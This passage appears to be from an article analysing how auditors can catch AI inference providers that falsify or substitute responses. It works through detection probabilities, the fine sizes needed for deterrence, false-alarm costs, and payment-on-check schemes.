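Lim and Yong save time by proving twelve requests together, but a single random draw then decides which chunks are checked for all twelve. If the provider falsifies one of the batch's 161 chunks, checking three catches it 1.86% of the time. Twelve separate draws, one per request, would catch it about 20% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies one chunk in every batch, the auditor needs to check 160 batches, or 1,920 requests. Song avoids this by giving each response its own challenge.

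### How large must the penalty be?

Let g be what the provider gains by cheating on one request, a the chance that the auditor checks that request, p the chance that the check exposes it, and F the fine. Cheating loses money on average if

a × p × F > g.

For Lim and Yong's single false chunk, p is 3/161. The fine must be more than 54 times the gain if the auditor checks every request, and more than 537 times if it checks one in ten.

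Suppose a service handles 300 million requests a day, the auditor checks 3,000 of them, and each substituted request saves the provider one cent. Then a is 1 in 100,000. If p is 1%, the fine must be more than $100,000 for each request the auditor catches to make substitution unprofitable. The daily totals give the same answer, because a provider that substitutes 10% of its requests saves $300,000 a day and can expect three flags.

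If every flag led to a fine, an honest provider with one false alarm per 100,000 audits would pay an average of $3,000 a day. If the fine applied only on days with four or more flags, it would have to be at least $850,000 to deter this cheater, who reaches four on only 35% of days. The honest provider would then pay an average of about three cents a day.

Hidden retries would make the necessary fines absurdly large. Karamuk and colleagues consider a cheater that a single draw catches 10% of the time and that keeps its gain only if it escapes. A fine of nine times the gain is enough to deter it. If the cheater can make five independent attempts and show only the best, it is caught only when all five would catch it, which happens once in 100,000 times. The fine then has to be 99,999 times the gain.

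A fine also works only if someone can collect it. A large company has assets and a reputation to lose, but a small reseller can close and reopen under another name, so it risks little more than whatever deposit it has paid.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest that users could pay only for answers that pass a check. This needs no deposit, but a provider can lose at most the price of the answer. If substitution saves half the price, the check has to run on every answer and catch more than half of the substituted ones.
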